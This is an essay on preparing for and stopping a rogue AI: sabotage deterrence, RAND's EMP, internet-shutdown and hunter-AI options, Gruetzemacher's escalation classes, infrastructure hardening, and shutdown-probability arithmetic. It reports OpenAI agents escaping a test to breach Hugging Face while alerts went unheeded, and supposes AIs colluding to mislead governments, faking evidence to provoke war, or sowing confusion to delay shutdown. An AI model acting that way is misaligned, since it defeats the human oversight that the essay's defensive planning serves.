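Sabotage requires less trust than a treaty, and countries can threaten it without long negotiations. But it still depends on leaders understanding what a rival is building and telling real evidence from fake. If both governments take their advice from AI systems that are cooperating with each other, neither will sabotage the other. An AI could also fake evidence of a dangerous foreign project to provoke a war.

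The plan also conflicts with good cybersecurity. Countries can deter each other only if their data centers remain vulnerable to sabotage, and the plan suggests formal understandings not to fortify them. But it also calls for AI companies to protect their models from theft. Defenses that keep out thieves would probably keep out many saboteurs too, so a government would have to decide which danger worried it more.

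### Stopping an AI that has spread

If prevention fails, a government may have to fight an AI that is running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme responses. Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction risks, chose options with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

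The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground, but the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might disable the power grid that people depend on but leave data centers working, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

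The second option is to shut down the internet, which would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet's designers built it to survive failures. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all. The United States has more influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level are American. But Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would need this directory, which was built for human convenience. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

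The third is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some could use up the computing power it needs, and others could hunt for its copies and delete them. The hunters could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have only stolen machines. But they would probably need a lot of freedom to win, and more freedom would make them harder to control. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

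He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center. When authorities know where an AI is running, such measures would probably do much less damage and carry less risk of war. An off-switch is therefore much less useful once the AI has spread, which is a strong reason to use it early.

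### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) offers a plan that includes smaller steps. He distinguishes hostile AI systems, which adapt to people's responses, from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which people keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the responses into three classes.

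| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident | Harm from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Local, at most one data center |
| 1 | Cutting networks and access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, divided networks | Severe, with possible collapse of supply chains |
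| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries | Catastrophic, with billions at risk of losing medical care, food or water |

After containing the AI, people still have to remove it. If they turn everything back on while copies survive, they will have to contain it again. The surest remedy is to replace the affected networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be very reluctant to do that.

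He would order a class of response only if the incident threatens at least as much damage as the response would cause. Preparation can therefore change the decision. Suppose a takeover would be a loss of 100, a national shutdown would be a loss of 20, and the shutdown would prevent the takeover half the time. The shutdown is then worth ordering only if the chance of takeover without it is above 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.4. If food stores, medicine and backup power reduce the loss from a shutdown to 5, the required chance falls to 0.1. Officials who think the chance is 0.25 would then order a shutdown only if these preparations were in place. With the preparations, an AI that wanted officials to hesitate would also have to create much more doubt.

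Gruetzemacher also wants safeguards that rely on physics and mathematics instead of on outwitting the AI. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless people regularly renew their authorization. Power stations could have shutdown controls that nobody can override through a network, and restarting a station could require two people to be present. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that such defenses, if they worked against superintelligence, would also protect people from a rogue state or a company whose superintelligence obeyed it.

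This hardening is meant to leave the AI only with methods that could easily fail or expose it, such as persuading people. This is another case of substitution, from the engineering route to the social one. Hardening therefore reduces the risk only if people are reasonably hard to persuade, and Hackenburg's experiments give some reason to doubt that they are.

Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically easier than slowing AI down, and some circuit breakers are probably cheap, but the larger measures look harder. He writes that no country has acted on research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and that it is unclear which organization could manage hardening infrastructure. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

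### Who has to act before a shutdown works

A data center's off switch works only if someone notices the danger, someone with authority decides to act, and the staff obey. At OpenAI, the first two steps failed several times. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

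OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is better than waiting for proof of danger, but AI agents can still do a lot in half an hour. The agents in the attack exchanged an average of about 280 messages and files every 30 minutes.

A government would find the decision harder than a company does. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acting as the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack, and a key need was to find out who was responsible. According to RAND's description of the design, they learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. That delay is realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to a break-in that began on July 11. If an AI deliberately created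 confusion, as Christiano fears, a real crisis could take longer to understand.

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that people notice an attack in time, a 0.6 chance that they then decide to shut the AI down, a 0.9 chance that their order is obeyed, and a 0.95 chance that the switch works. The chance of a successful shutdown is then 0.31. A perfect switch would raise it only to 0.32, while a 0.9 chance of deciding to shut the AI down would raise it to 0.46. Legal authority, rehearsals and protection for staff who raise the alarm could therefore be worth more than a better switch. Stix and colleagues similarly call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

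Automation could remove some of these human steps, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This is reasonable for a single test or data center, where a false alarm does little harm. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down a country's power, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Even after an automatic shutdown, people must decide when to turn the machines back on, and a hostile AI's owners, customers and political allies may all want them back on soon.
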